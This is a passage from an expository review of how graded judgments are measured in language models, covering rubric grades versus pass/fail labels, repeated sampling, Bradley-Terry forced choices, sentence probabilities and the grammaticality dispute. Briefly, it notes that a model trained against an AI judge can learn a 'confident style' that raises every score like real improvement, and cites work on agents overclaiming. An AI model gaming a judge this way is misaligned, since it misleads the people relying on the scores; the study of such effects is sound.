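| Mean 7, standard deviation 2 | 6.7% | 9.2% | 84.1% |

The pass rate at one cutoff gives only the number of standard deviations between that cutoff and the mean, which is one equation with two unknowns. The pass rate at the second cutoff gives another equation, and together they determine the mean and the standard deviation.

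The argument assumes that the scores are jointly normally distributed across all the criteria and that the cutoffs stay fixed. Without the first assumption, a third grade still reveals many stretches, but uneven changes within a grade can go undetected. The second assumption matters because, as *LLM-Rubric* (2025) shows, doubling a judge's average scores, their spread and the cutoffs leaves the probability of every rating unchanged. For example, a mean of 12, a standard deviation of 2 and cutoffs at 8 and 10 give the same probabilities as the first row of the table.

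Cole trained a small Qwen model on two collections of problems, MATH and SciBench (college-level science). A larger Qwen model graded each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on seven criteria. He estimated the distribution of the underlying scores from 8,192 early answers per collection, then stretched one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5, for a total of 14 stretches across the two collections.

None of them changed the pass/fail results, as the mathematics guarantees. With three grades, all of them changed the results, moving 2% to 11% of the probability from some combinations of grades to others. A sample of 1,024 answers was enough to detect the change in at least 96.5% of simulated tests. However, those tests used the exact values of both distributions, which a researcher would have to estimate.

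Cole made these stretches himself, so the experiment can't show how often training produces one. He also found that the judge's cutoffs drifted during training by more than chance would explain, so his second assumption was only approximately true.

To describe ordinary improvement, Cole also had to assume that it is a change in one shared quality that moves all the criteria together. On MATH and SciBench, the reference model built on this assumption predicted later grades much better than assuming no change. On MATH, its error in the predicted grade frequencies was 0.119, against 0.322. On HealthBench, which covers medical questions, it did worse than assuming no change, with an error of 0.142 against 0.106. Cole suggests that the criteria improve separately there because medical tasks are so varied. The poor result on HealthBench doesn't affect his argument about stretches, which doesn't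 require a shared quality, but it does mean that his account of ordinary improvement may not hold on a new task.

Adding more grades doesn't always help either. If a model learns a confident style that raises its score on every criterion as much as real improvement would, we can't tell the two apart even from exact scores. Cole constructed two cases with identical grades whose predicted accuracy differed by 18 percentage points.

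For the toxic comments, a second threshold at 6 would be enough to distinguish the two models. The first model would place the insult below 6 and the death threat above it, while the second would place both above 6.

### Rebuilding degrees from repeated answers

Yes/no answers can still contain information about degrees if they vary. Suppose that a model judges an item at $x$, that random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ shifts this judgment each time, and that the model says yes when the result exceeds the threshold $t$. Then

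$$P(\text{yes}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{x - t}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a threshold of 0, two judgments of 0.5 and 1.5 give these rates:

| Noise ($\sigma$) | Yes rate at 0.5 | Yes rate at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With a noise of 1, the researcher can infer the judgments from the rates. Ten answers per item aren't really enough, because the gap between 0.69 and 0.93 is only about one and a half standard errors. With 100 answers, it is more than four. With a noise of 0.05, no realistic number of answers would help, since the judgments are 10 and 30 standard deviations above the threshold. The steadier model may have an equally good or better grasp of degrees, but its yes/no answers give less evidence of it.

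The variation in a model's answers also has to come from its judgment. A model that answers at random a tenth of the time will say yes to 95% of questions about every item far above the threshold, so averaging its answers doesn't show how those items differ in degree.

Current models often vary very little when they answer the same question again. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 reports by other models eight times each, choosing among three verdicts, and gave the same verdict all eight times for 91% of them. Brousse and Radpour raised the temperature as far as 2.0 for some of their sentences and still got nearly identical ratings. Temperature spreads answers out only if the model gives some probability to more than one of them. (Huang's decisiveness parameter plays much the same part as $\sigma$ here.)

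Varying the wording produces more variation, but that variation isn't always useful. In Huang and colleagues' study of moral stories, a model's average verdict on a story was completely one-sided in 81% of cases when it answered in free sentences, and in 57% when it chose between lettered statements. The lettered answers look more graded, but they also changed more often when the question named the opposite term (27% of cases, against 8% for free sentences), so some of the apparent degrees probably come from the wording.

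If the model's probabilities are available, the researcher doesn't need to repeat the question. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) divides the probability of yes by the combined probability of yes and no. This gives a continuous score, whereas a single printed yes or no loses most of the information about how items rank.

The probability that a model gives its binary verdict may not show degrees if the model reasons in writing first, because the reasoning has usually settled the verdict before the model writes it. The experiments in *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) included 279 verdicts written after such reasoning, and the lowest probability the judge model gave to the verdict it printed was 0.99998.

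### Why averaging works better with people

People's yes/no answers, when averaged, track their ratings. In *Measuring Gradience in Speakers' Grammaticality Judgements*, Lau, Clark and Lappin (2014) used Google Translate to convert 500 English sentences into Norwegian, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese and back, which gave 2,500 sentences, including the originals, ranging from natural to garbled. People judged them as natural or unnatural, on a four-point scale, or, for a tenth of the sentences, on a 100-point slider. The average binary answers, from about 14 people per sentence, correlated at 0.92 with the average four-point ratings and at 0.93 with the slider ratings. Bader and Häussler (2010), in *Toward a model of grammaticality judgments*, also found a high correlation between quick binary judgments and ratings for which people chose their own numbers.

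One reason is that people have different thresholds. In *Human acceptability judgements for extractive sentence compression*, Handler, Dillon and O'Connor (2019) asked crowdworkers whether a longer sentence could be shortened to a given shorter one. On average, workers said yes 40% of the time, with a standard deviation between workers of 22 percentage points. If a slightly awkward sentence satisfies only the tolerant workers and a natural one satisfies almost everyone, the share of yes answers reflects how natural the sentence is. But a fair comparison requires a similar mix of strict and tolerant judges for each sentence. When Handler and colleagues' statistical model accounted for which worker was answering, its AUC for predicting the answers rose from 0.69 to 0.81.

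Lau and colleagues discuss an objection to this explanation, that each person may see sentences as simply good or bad, and the averages look graded only because people disagree. Averaged binary answers can't settle this, so they compared individual ratings of sentences with ratings of whether portraits showed men or women and of how fat or thin drawn figures were. People rarely chose the middle answers for gender but often did for body weight. Their ratings of sentences resembled those for body weight, so individuals themselves seem to judge sentences by degree. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) provides further support, reporting that people often gave intermediate ratings with high confidence, so a middle answer needn't mean that they were unsure.

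*Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability* (2016), a later article by the same three researchers, cautions that graded answers don't rule out an all-or-nothing grammar in people's heads. Other influences, such as how hard a sentence is to process, could make the answers graded. Similarly, a model's answers don't establish what produced them.

Brousse and Radpour point out that repeated samples from one model vary around a single fixed judgment, unlike answers from many people. A panel of different models would be closer to asking many people. But if ten models each give the same answer every time and seven of them say yes, the 70% describes the panel, and none of the models needs to understand degrees to produce it.

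### More thresholds, or many forced choices

A researcher can test a single model that gives the same answer every time by asking yes/no questions at several thresholds, like the four questions about customer satisfaction described earlier. Four thresholds separate five levels without relying on random variation in its answers. But counting the yes answers treats the levels as evenly spaced, which they may not be. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends estimating each threshold with a Rasch model instead, and warns that treating ordered answers as evenly spaced numbers can reverse the apparent direction of an effect.

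The thresholds also have to stay in order, which agreement between models doesn't guarantee. Sachdeva and Boudol's nine models agreed fairly well about whether comments promoted violence, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758 (1 would be perfect agreement), but their thresholds for that question were out of order.

Forced choices offer another way to recover degrees. If a model compares each item with many others, those items act as thresholds for it. Even a model whose answers never vary will then reveal its complete order, which yes/no questions with one threshold can't do. Recovering the distances between items requires more. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives each item a score $z$ and assumes that

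$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_i} + e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose that a model picks the death threat over the insult as more toxic in 73% of choices. The difference between their scores is then $\ln(0.73/0.27)$, or about 1. If the insult beats the sarcastic remark by the same margin, the threat should beat the remark in about 88% of choices. If it does so much more or less often, a single scale doesn't describe the model's choices well. (In practice a computer finds the scores that best fit all the choices together.)

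Distances between scores therefore depend on variation in the outcomes here too. If the threat wins every comparison, the fitted gap grows without limit and only the order is meaningful. The scores are also relative, because adding 10 to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. As *SABER-Math* (2026) notes, an item with the top score may only be the best of a weak group. Determining whether a comment is toxic at all requires some items with a known level of toxicity.

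*Who can we trust?* (2026) describes a version that uses the model's probabilities instead of its final choices. If the model gives the death threat a probability of 0.73 in a single comparison, the fit uses that number directly. The researcher still has to average over both orders.

Comparing every pair of 100 items takes 4,950 comparisons. *SABER-Math* reduces the number with a tournament that mostly matches items of similar standing, because lopsided comparisons provide little information. Twenty rounds with 100 items would need only 1,000 comparisons. According to earlier work reviewed in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026), the Bradley-Terry model has a small advantage over counting wins when the language model compares only some of the pairs. The same review reports an experiment in which ChatGPT-3.5, a much older model, estimated the difficulty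 of 658 reading questions. Its forced choices gave a rank correlation of 0.404, and its direct ratings gave only 0.183.

Licht and colleagues found a smaller and more mixed advantage for forced choices. Forced choices with a Bradley-Terry model gave better scores than printed ratings, but probability-weighted ratings usually ordered the texts at least as well. When Llama 3.3 70B judged campaign advertisements without worked examples, the forced choices had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores, compared with 0.89 for the weighted ratings. But the forced choices had a smaller typical error, 0.19 compared with 0.29. They ordered the advertisements slightly worse but spaced them better, as we would expect if they avoided the bunching in Llama's ratings. The human scores also came from a Bradley-Terry model, which may have helped the forced choices on spacing.

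For people, the two approaches can agree closely. Langsford and colleagues used a Thurstone model, which resembles Bradley-Terry but assumes normally distributed noise, to place their sentences on a common scale. That scale agreed well with the five-point ratings, and they concluded that the rating scale had imposed little structure of its own on people's judgments.

### All-or-nothing thinking and the case for pass/fail

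Critics of splitting graded quantities in two also worry about how it affects people who read the results. Statisticians call the tendency to treat the two sides of a cutoff as different in kind "dichotomania". The usual example is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" when its p-value is below 0.05.

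In *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025) tested twelve models in August and September 2024 for this error, which two of the three researchers had earlier studied in academics. In one question, 52% of patients recovered with drug A and 44% with drug B, and the models had to say which drug was more likely to help a new patient, or that nobody could tell. With no prior information, the probability that drug A is better is one minus half the p-value, which is 97.55% for a p-value of 0.049 and 97.45% for 0.051. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose drug A in all 100 trials at 0.049 and in none at 0.051. GPT-4o chose it in 100 trials at 0.049 and in 31 at 0.051. Adding the American Statistical Association's warnings against relying on thresholds didn't help. With the warnings added, Claude 3 Haiku, which had chosen drug A every time without them, also began to switch at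 0.05.

The experiment concerns p-values, so it applies to pass/fail labels only by analogy. It still shows that an all-or-nothing answer is poor evidence that a model lacks information about degrees, since the question included the exact p-value. Averaging repeated answers would have recovered part of the order of the p-values for GPT-4o, which chose A 31 times at 0.051, 10 times at 0.099 and never at 0.101. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose count of A answers went from 100 to 0 with nothing in between, averaging would have shown only which side of the threshold a p-value was on.

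Many engineers still prefer pass/fail labels for practical reasons. The AI Evals FAQ's *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (2025) argues that people disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4 and often pick a middle value to avoid a hard decision. A binary label forces them to decide and is faster to assign. The FAQ also argues that rating scales need larger samples to detect differences. This can be true when the ratings are very noisy, but splitting a good scale in two usually loses information and so requires larger samples.

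The FAQ suggests tracking gradual progress with several binary checks, such as whether an answer contains each of five expected facts, which gives a total from 0 to 5. This works well for qualities that depend on how many parts are present, but less well for toxicity, where one death threat is worse than any number of mild insults. Toxicity would need checks that describe rising levels of severity.

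Grading law exams involves the same trade-off. *SoK* (2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, reports that experts agree most when each criterion is binary, but it also warns that coarser labels discard information. Cole recommends keeping at least three grades for each criterion: fully met, partially met and not met. An undecided grader can use the middle grade to avoid choosing, but it was far from a default in Cole's own data, where the judge used it for about 17% of its grades.

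## When formats disagree, which one shows what the model understands?

A model may do well on a forced-choice question, badly on a rating scale, and differently again when it answers in its own words. Researchers disagree about which result to believe. Some credit the model with the ability it shows in the least demanding format that is still fair. The linguist Roni Katzir holds that a language model's behaviour is direct evidence of its competence, so a failure means the competence is missing. Others hold that each format measures a different ability and that none has priority.

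Much of the argument has been about grammar, where researchers have a measure that uses neither numbers nor yes/no questions.

### The probability of a sentence

Multiplying the probabilities that a model gives to the successive tokens of a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence:

$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

Surprisal is $-\log_2 P$, so a less probable sentence has a higher surprisal. The researcher takes a minimal pair (two sentences that differ only in the feature being tested) and checks which one the model assigns a higher probability, without asking the model anything. Futrell (2026) gives an example from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, which assigns "The keys to the cabinets are rusty" about 3.25 times the probability of "The key to the cabinets are rusty".

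The sentences have to match because many things besides grammar affect their probability. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about $2^{-49}$ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about $2^{-55}$. The ungrammatical one is about 64 times as probable, presumably because its words are more common. Length matters too, since every extra word multiplies the probability by a number below 1.

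The measure also works only for some properties. Other things being equal, grammatical and plausible sentences tend to be more probable than ungrammatical and implausible ones, but a toxic comment may be very probable. To measure toxicity this way, a researcher would have to compare sentences about the comment, such as "This comment is toxic" and "This comment is harmless", which again raises the problem of choosing opposite terms.

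In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy compared sentence probabilities with models' answers to questions. They tested three sizes of Google's Flan-T5 and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. For grammar, they used 735 minimal pairs, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". They asked the models whether each sentence was a good sentence of English, yes or no, and separately which of the two was better.

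The probabilities nearly always gave the best results across the experiments, which also covered word prediction and plausibility. The forced choice did better than the yes/no question for every model that performed above chance. The further the question was from simply predicting the next word, the less the answers correlated with the probabilities.

The yes/no comparison slightly favours the probability test, which a model passes by ranking two sentences correctly. To pass the yes/no test, the model also needs a well-placed threshold, so that "yes" is more probable than "no" for the good sentence and less probable for the bad one. The forced choice is the fairer comparison. Hu and Levy's results support their conclusion that failing such questions isn't conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

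### Four measures on the same sentences

Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, added a rating scale to the comparison. They tested three 7-billion-parameter models, each in a raw and an instruction-trained version, on pairs such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". Two of the models, Falcon and MPT, did no better than chance with any question, although their probabilities ranked 71% to 97% of pairs correctly, depending on the set of sentences. The third, Mistral, gave these results on the nanny type of sentence:

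| | Raw version | Instruction-trained version | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence probabilities | 82% | 73% | 50% |
| Forced choice | 63% | 84% | 50% |
| Rating from 1 to 7 | 46% | 61% | 50% |
| Yes/no, both sentences right | 14% | 46% | 25% |

The instruction-trained Mistral did better in the forced choice than its sentence probabilities would suggest. Instruction training lowered its probability score and raised its forced-choice score. Sentence probabilities therefore don't set an upper limit on what a model can do when asked.

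Scores are lower for the yes/no question than for the rating scale, but the two rows use different scoring rules. In the last row, a model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both sentences of a pair. If its errors are independent, 46% of pairs means about 68% of single sentences, since 0.68 × 0.68 is 0.46. Ties lower the rating scores, because a model that gives both sentences a 6 gets no credit. The raw version's 14% is below chance, which can happen when a model usually gives both sentences the same answer.

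Kauf and colleagues mention another weakness of sentence probabilities. People tend to write about what is new or unusual and leave out what everybody knows, so an ordinary event may be rare in the text that models learn from.

### Do extra demands still matter for large models?

If a question makes demands beyond the ability it is meant to test, those demands should lower weaker models' scores more than stronger models' scores. Hu and Michael Frank tested this in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* with thirteen base models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. They compared sentence probabilities with answers to explicit questions on grammar and word prediction. They also compared forced choices with free answers on two kinds of reasoning problem.

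The gap between the easier and the harder format shrank with model size in three of the four areas. The evidence was strong for word prediction and analogies, but the effect was only just significant for grammar ($p = 0.046$). It wasn't significant in the fourth area, reflective reasoning, where the obvious answer is wrong. The Pythia models mostly didn't follow the pattern. Hu and Frank also tested one 7-billion-parameter model at ten points during its training. On analogies and word prediction, the ability appeared earlier with the easier format.

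These results are from early 2024, and none of the models had chatbot training. The trend suggests that today's much larger models should have little trouble understanding a simple question about a sentence. According to *Comparing human and language models sentence processing difficulties on complex structures* (2026), the strongest models now score high on both difficult sentences and the simpler ones used for comparison, so many older grammar tests can no longer reveal a gap between the two.

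A model can understand a question and still have a response bias. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is not a small model, answered "no" to nearly all of Huang's moral questions, whatever their wording. So the 2024 trend doesn't justify ignoring the format for large models. Researchers also can't easily repeat the comparison on commercial models whose developers withhold the probabilities. OpenAI, for example, withdrew access to them for one of its models.

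### The dispute over grammaticality

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, used the plain yes/no format. Between November 2022 and February 2023, they asked ChatGPT and two earlier OpenAI models, davinci-002 and davinci-003, whether each of 80 sentences was grammatically correct. Half of the sentences were correct, and they asked each question ten times. The models were right 57.2% of the time and answered yes 74.7% of the time. On average, nearly two of a model's ten answers to a sentence differed from its usual answer. The 80 people who took the same test did much better.

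Dentella and colleagues argue that models don't get tired or distracted, so their answers should be at least as stable as people's. Their argument is close to Katzir's view, because it leaves little besides missing knowledge to explain a model's failure.

The bias towards yes explains less of the low accuracy than one might expect. Davinci-003 said yes 89.1% of the time and was right 55.6% of the time, which means that it accepted about 95% of the good sentences and 84% of the bad ones. That gives a $d'$ of 0.64. With a perfectly placed threshold, signal detection theory predicts an accuracy of only 63%, and in a forced choice between random sentences 68%. (The calculation pools eight kinds of sentence, which could hide some sensitivity if the model's threshold varied between them.)

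Hu and colleagues replied by writing a matched partner for each sentence and comparing the probabilities of the two. The two davinci models now ranked the sentences correctly in nearly all pairs, except those with clauses nested inside one another, as in "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died". People had scored only 47.1% on that type. The difference in surprisal also correlated with how many people accepted a sentence, at −0.74 and −0.67 for the two models.

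They also questioned some of the labels. For example, 43% of the participants accepted "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the original study counted as ungrammatical. They then repeated the yes/no test with the exact instructions given to people, which were to answer C for correct and N for not correct. The bias towards yes disappeared for every model except davinci-002, but davinci-003 remained near chance, as we would expect from the calculation above. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people.

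Dentella and her two co-authors replied twice. In *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans* (Leivada, Dentella and Günther, 2024), they object to generalising from one task to another. A model that ranks pairs correctly may still lack a human-like grasp of grammar, just as a broken clock can show the right time at one moment. They apply the same caution to failures, and stress that their original claim was only about judging whether sentences are well formed.

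Leivada, Günther and Dentella also object that people judged single sentences while the models got pairs. In *Reply to Hu et al* (2024), they looked for the surprisal threshold that best separated all the good sentences from all the bad ones. That threshold classified only 60% of sentences correctly for davinci-002 and 58% for davinci-003, almost the same as the original yes/no answers. In a longer article, they repeat the analysis for Hu and Frank's thirteen models, with accuracies between 55% and 61%.

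These figures are compatible with near-perfect ranking of the pairs. Suppose that the surprisal of grammatical sentences varies with a standard deviation of 10 bits because of their words, length and subject, and that a grammatical error always adds 5 bits. Within a matched pair everything but the error cancels out, so the bad sentence always has the higher surprisal and the model ranks 100% of the pairs correctly. Across all the sentences, the best threshold lies 2.5 bits from the centre of each group. Its accuracy is

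$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{2.5}{10}\right) \approx 0.60$$

A poor threshold result therefore shows that raw surprisal mixes information about grammar with a lot of other information, not that the probabilities lack information about grammar. Leivada and colleagues anticipate this defence and reply that people can judge one sentence without a matched partner, so a model that needs one differs from people. This is a fair point, because matched pairs show that a model's probabilities respond to grammar, while judging a single sentence also requires separating grammar from everything else that makes a sentence unusual. When asked, the davinci models apparently couldn't do this but GPT-4 apparently could, though Leivada and colleagues found at least one odd scoring decision, in which the answer "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" counted as a correct C.

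*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a review of the field, mostly sides with Hu and colleagues. It grants that grammaticality may not come in degrees for a single sentence, but argues that the strength of a model's preference within a pair can still reveal graded knowledge. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2025) have since tested larger models. In *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, they collected 1,200 judgments from Bard, ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 and concluded that model size matters but that the models still fall short of people.

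### Who may look back at the sentence?

A related dispute concerns comprehension. Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2023), in *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, asked seven models short questions about who did what to whom. In one of them, Cleo kisses Alice, Mary kisses both Cleo and Alice, and the question is whether Mary was kissed. The expected answer is no, because the text doesn't describe anyone kissing Mary. People answered correctly about 90% of the time, much more often than most of the models.

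Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, suspected that people had solved the puzzles by looking back at the statement. In a preregistered study, they gave the same puzzles to 120 people. The half who saw the statement and question together got 85.2% right, and the half who saw the question only after the statement had gone got 73.0%. Falcon 180B scored 76%, GPT-4 81% and o1, an early reasoning model, 100%.

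They take the 73% as the more natural measure of human comprehension, which may be right for everyday listening. But a language model has the whole prompt available when it answers, so it can in effect always reread. People who could reread are therefore arguably the fairer comparison, and they beat both GPT-4 and Falcon. Only o1's result is the same whichever group one chooses.

Other findings weaken the original conclusion whichever group is the right one. About 40% of the puzzles used verbs such as "kiss" and "hug", which readers could reasonably take to be mutual. People and the weakest models made more mistakes on those puzzles. Two of the researchers also rescored the models' longer answers and judged a quarter of the original scores wrong or ungenerous.

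Goldberg and colleagues compared the probabilities that Llama 2 70B assigned to the right and wrong answers after each statement. The right answer was more probable every time. Because both versions contain the same statement, the comparison measures which answer the model prefers, much like an ordinary yes/no question. Some of the improvement may therefore come from avoiding randomly drawn answers or from a different prompt.

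They also checked seven sentences the original paper had used to illustrate models' grammar mistakes. People's average ratings contradicted the expected label for six of them. GPT-4o's ratings of similar sentences were closer to ordinary people's under the ordinary instructions. When asked to answer as professional linguists would, it matched the expected labels for five of the seven. A low score in such cases may mean that the model answered a different question from the one the researcher intended.

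The published version, *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better* (Rakshit, Hu and colleagues, 2026), maintains the main conclusions. Two of its four authors had also written the reply about grammaticality, so it isn't an independent assessment of the dispute.

### Does more time help a model?

Katzir (2023) argues in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* that people and models fail for different reasons. People stumble over nested clauses because they run out of working memory. They often succeed with more time, so they failed because of the conditions rather than a lack of knowledge. He writes of language models that "their behavior directly reflects their competence". When GPT-3.5 failed to understand a sentence with nested clauses, he told it to think a bit longer, and it failed again.

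Later evidence has weakened that argument. Millière and Rathkopf point out that models often solve problems after written reasoning that they fail when they must answer at once. They also describe Huginn, an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it produces a word. Huginn had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone making lamps from glow sticks in jars, who needed larger jars "because the ___ were too big". It preferred "jars" with little processing and the correct "glow sticks" with more. The model and the sentence were the same both times, so the first answer wasn't evidence that the model couldn't work out the correct one.

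If we defend Katzir's view by saying that a model has one competence when it answers immediately and another when it reasons, then its competence would also have to differ between a rating scale and a forced choice, since the same model can pass one and fail the other. This is close to saying that each format measures its own ability.

One of Katzir's examples also shows how a forced choice can mislead. He asked ChatGPT which of two sentences was better: "The person that Mary met yesterday and that John will talk to Ed about ..." or "The person that Mary met yesterday and that John will talk to Ed about ...". The second is ungrammatical, but ChatGPT preferred it as clearer and more informative. It may have missed the error, as Katzir believes, or it may have taken "better" to refer to style. His main claim, that such models are poor theories of how people learn language, also rests on arguments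 that don't depend on whether every failure reveals missing knowledge, including how much more text models need than children.

### Easier formats can hide failures too

Millière and Rathkopf argue that a model may fail in a demanding format despite having the ability being tested, or succeed in an easy one without having it. They call a demand auxiliary if it lowers performance but is independent of that ability. Choosing among seven numbers is auxiliary to recognising toxicity, since one can recognise a vicious comment without knowing what a 5 means. Deciding how bad a comment has to be before it counts as toxic is a less clear case, because the answer depends partly on what "toxic" means. An easier format that removes this decision may fail to test some of the understanding a researcher wanted to measure.

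They also describe interference, in which a model has learned a general method but something else it has learned disrupts its use. Small models trained on a type of arithmetic can contain a correct general procedure while memorised answers still cause errors on new problems. A model with only a table of memorised sums could do well on familiar problems but have no general ability to add.

Hu and Frank's own experiments include a case where the easier format makes small models look more capable than they are. In one problem, a coat and a chair cost $13 together, the chair costs $10 more than the coat, and the model has to give the price of the coat. The obvious answer is $3, but the right one is $1.50. When the models had to choose between these two kinds of answer, the small ones slightly preferred the right answers, while the larger ones strongly preferred the obvious ones. But when the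 small models answered freely, they mostly gave answers of neither kind, so their success in the forced choice was little evidence that they could solve the problem.

A model may also do well on minimal pairs without having learned a grammatical rule. Leivada and colleagues suggest that models may prefer grammatical sentences because similar sentences are common in training data. Pairing controls for the words but not for how often they occur together. Researchers can test this explanation with rare word combinations, where the rule still applies but frequency is little help.

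Comparisons should be fair to people as well as models. Millière and Rathkopf describe an earlier experiment with nested clauses in which people received instructions, training and feedback, while the models received none. When a later researcher gave the models a few examples, the models did as well as people or better. Crediting a model with its best result is reasonable only if people had a comparable chance to show theirs.

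### Ratings and written answers about human rights

For questions without a right answer, the easiest format may not measure what the researcher cares about. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, and translated them into seven other languages. Models rated each restriction from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse). The models also wrote a paragraph about each restriction, which GPT-4.1 placed on the same scale.

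Samway and colleagues compared eleven models with four people on 20 of the scenarios. None of the models differed significantly from the people in their ratings, but nine did in their written answers, and most of those nine endorsed restrictions more often than the people did. Someone who had used only the rating scale might have concluded that the models shared people's views.

With only four people and 20 scenarios, though, finding no significant difference is weak evidence of agreement. The shift in the written answers could also come partly from how GPT-4.1 scored them. In a check on 100 answers, two human readers gave the same score to only 56%, though they were within one point of each other on 95%. GPT-4.1's score was seldom far from both of theirs, but even a small tendency to score conditional support as endorsement would add up over many answers.

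Llama 3.3 70B showed some of the largest differences between ratings and written answers, and two Qwen models showed some of the smallest. Other studies also found that Llama tends to choose the ends of a scale, which may have contributed. Samway and colleagues rely mainly on the written answers because people usually ask models for text rather than numbers. That is a good reason if the aim is to predict what users will read, but it doesn't make written answers a better measure of what the model understands about rights.

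### When several formats agree

Results from different formats are often related, so the formats don't each measure an entirely separate ability. In Huang's study of moral dilemmas, free-text choices and numeric ratings correlated strongly. Hu and Levy found that agreement with the sentence probabilities declined gradually as the questions became less direct, which suggests that the formats draw on some of the same information but lose different amounts of it.

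It helps to use several formats with different weaknesses. A habit of choosing 4 affects ratings but has no obvious effect on a forced choice, and a preference for the first option affects the forced choice but not a rating of one item. If both formats rank the items in the same order, neither habit is likely to be responsible. Qiu, Duan and Cai (2024) used several formats in *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople*. ChatGPT rated sentences against a reference sentence, rated them on a seven-point scale, and chose the more grammatical of two sentences. The material covered 148 grammatical phenomena.

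Agreement means less if the formats share a bias. For *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), Song, Choi and colleagues gave eight open models two questionnaires about values and two about personality. The average correlation between rankings was 0.74 for the two values questionnaires and 0.77 for the two personality questionnaires. The researchers also measured the probabilities the models assigned to various replies to real users' questions. But the rankings from those probabilities correlated with the questionnaire rankings at only 0.11 to 0.31.

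Song and colleagues found that questionnaire items make it obvious which value or trait they measure, so a model can give consistent and socially desirable answers. When they rewrote the items to be less obvious, the answers became less consistent. In people, the two kinds of measure were related, since a person's questionnaire results helped to predict which of the replies they identified with.

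A small calculation shows how a shared bias produces such figures. Suppose that each of two questionnaires measures the sum of a true disposition with variance 1, a pull towards desirable answers with variance 2, and its own random noise with variance 1. A third measure contains the same disposition and noise with variance 1, but no such pull. Then

$$r_{12} = \frac{1 + 2}{4} = 0.75, \qquad r_{13} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{4 \times 2}} \approx 0.35$$

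The questionnaires agree well with each other, although the disposition accounts for only a quarter of the variation in either. Other combinations would give similar correlations, including one in which the third measure is the faulty one, so we can't identify the bias from the correlations alone.

Some errors affect every format because they occur before the model chooses an answer. If a model judges plausibility by how common the words are, its ratings, yes/no answers, forced choices and sentence probabilities may all be wrong about the same sentences. To detect this, the researcher has to change the sentences rather than add a fifth format, for example by including plausible sentences made of rare words and absurd ones made of common words.
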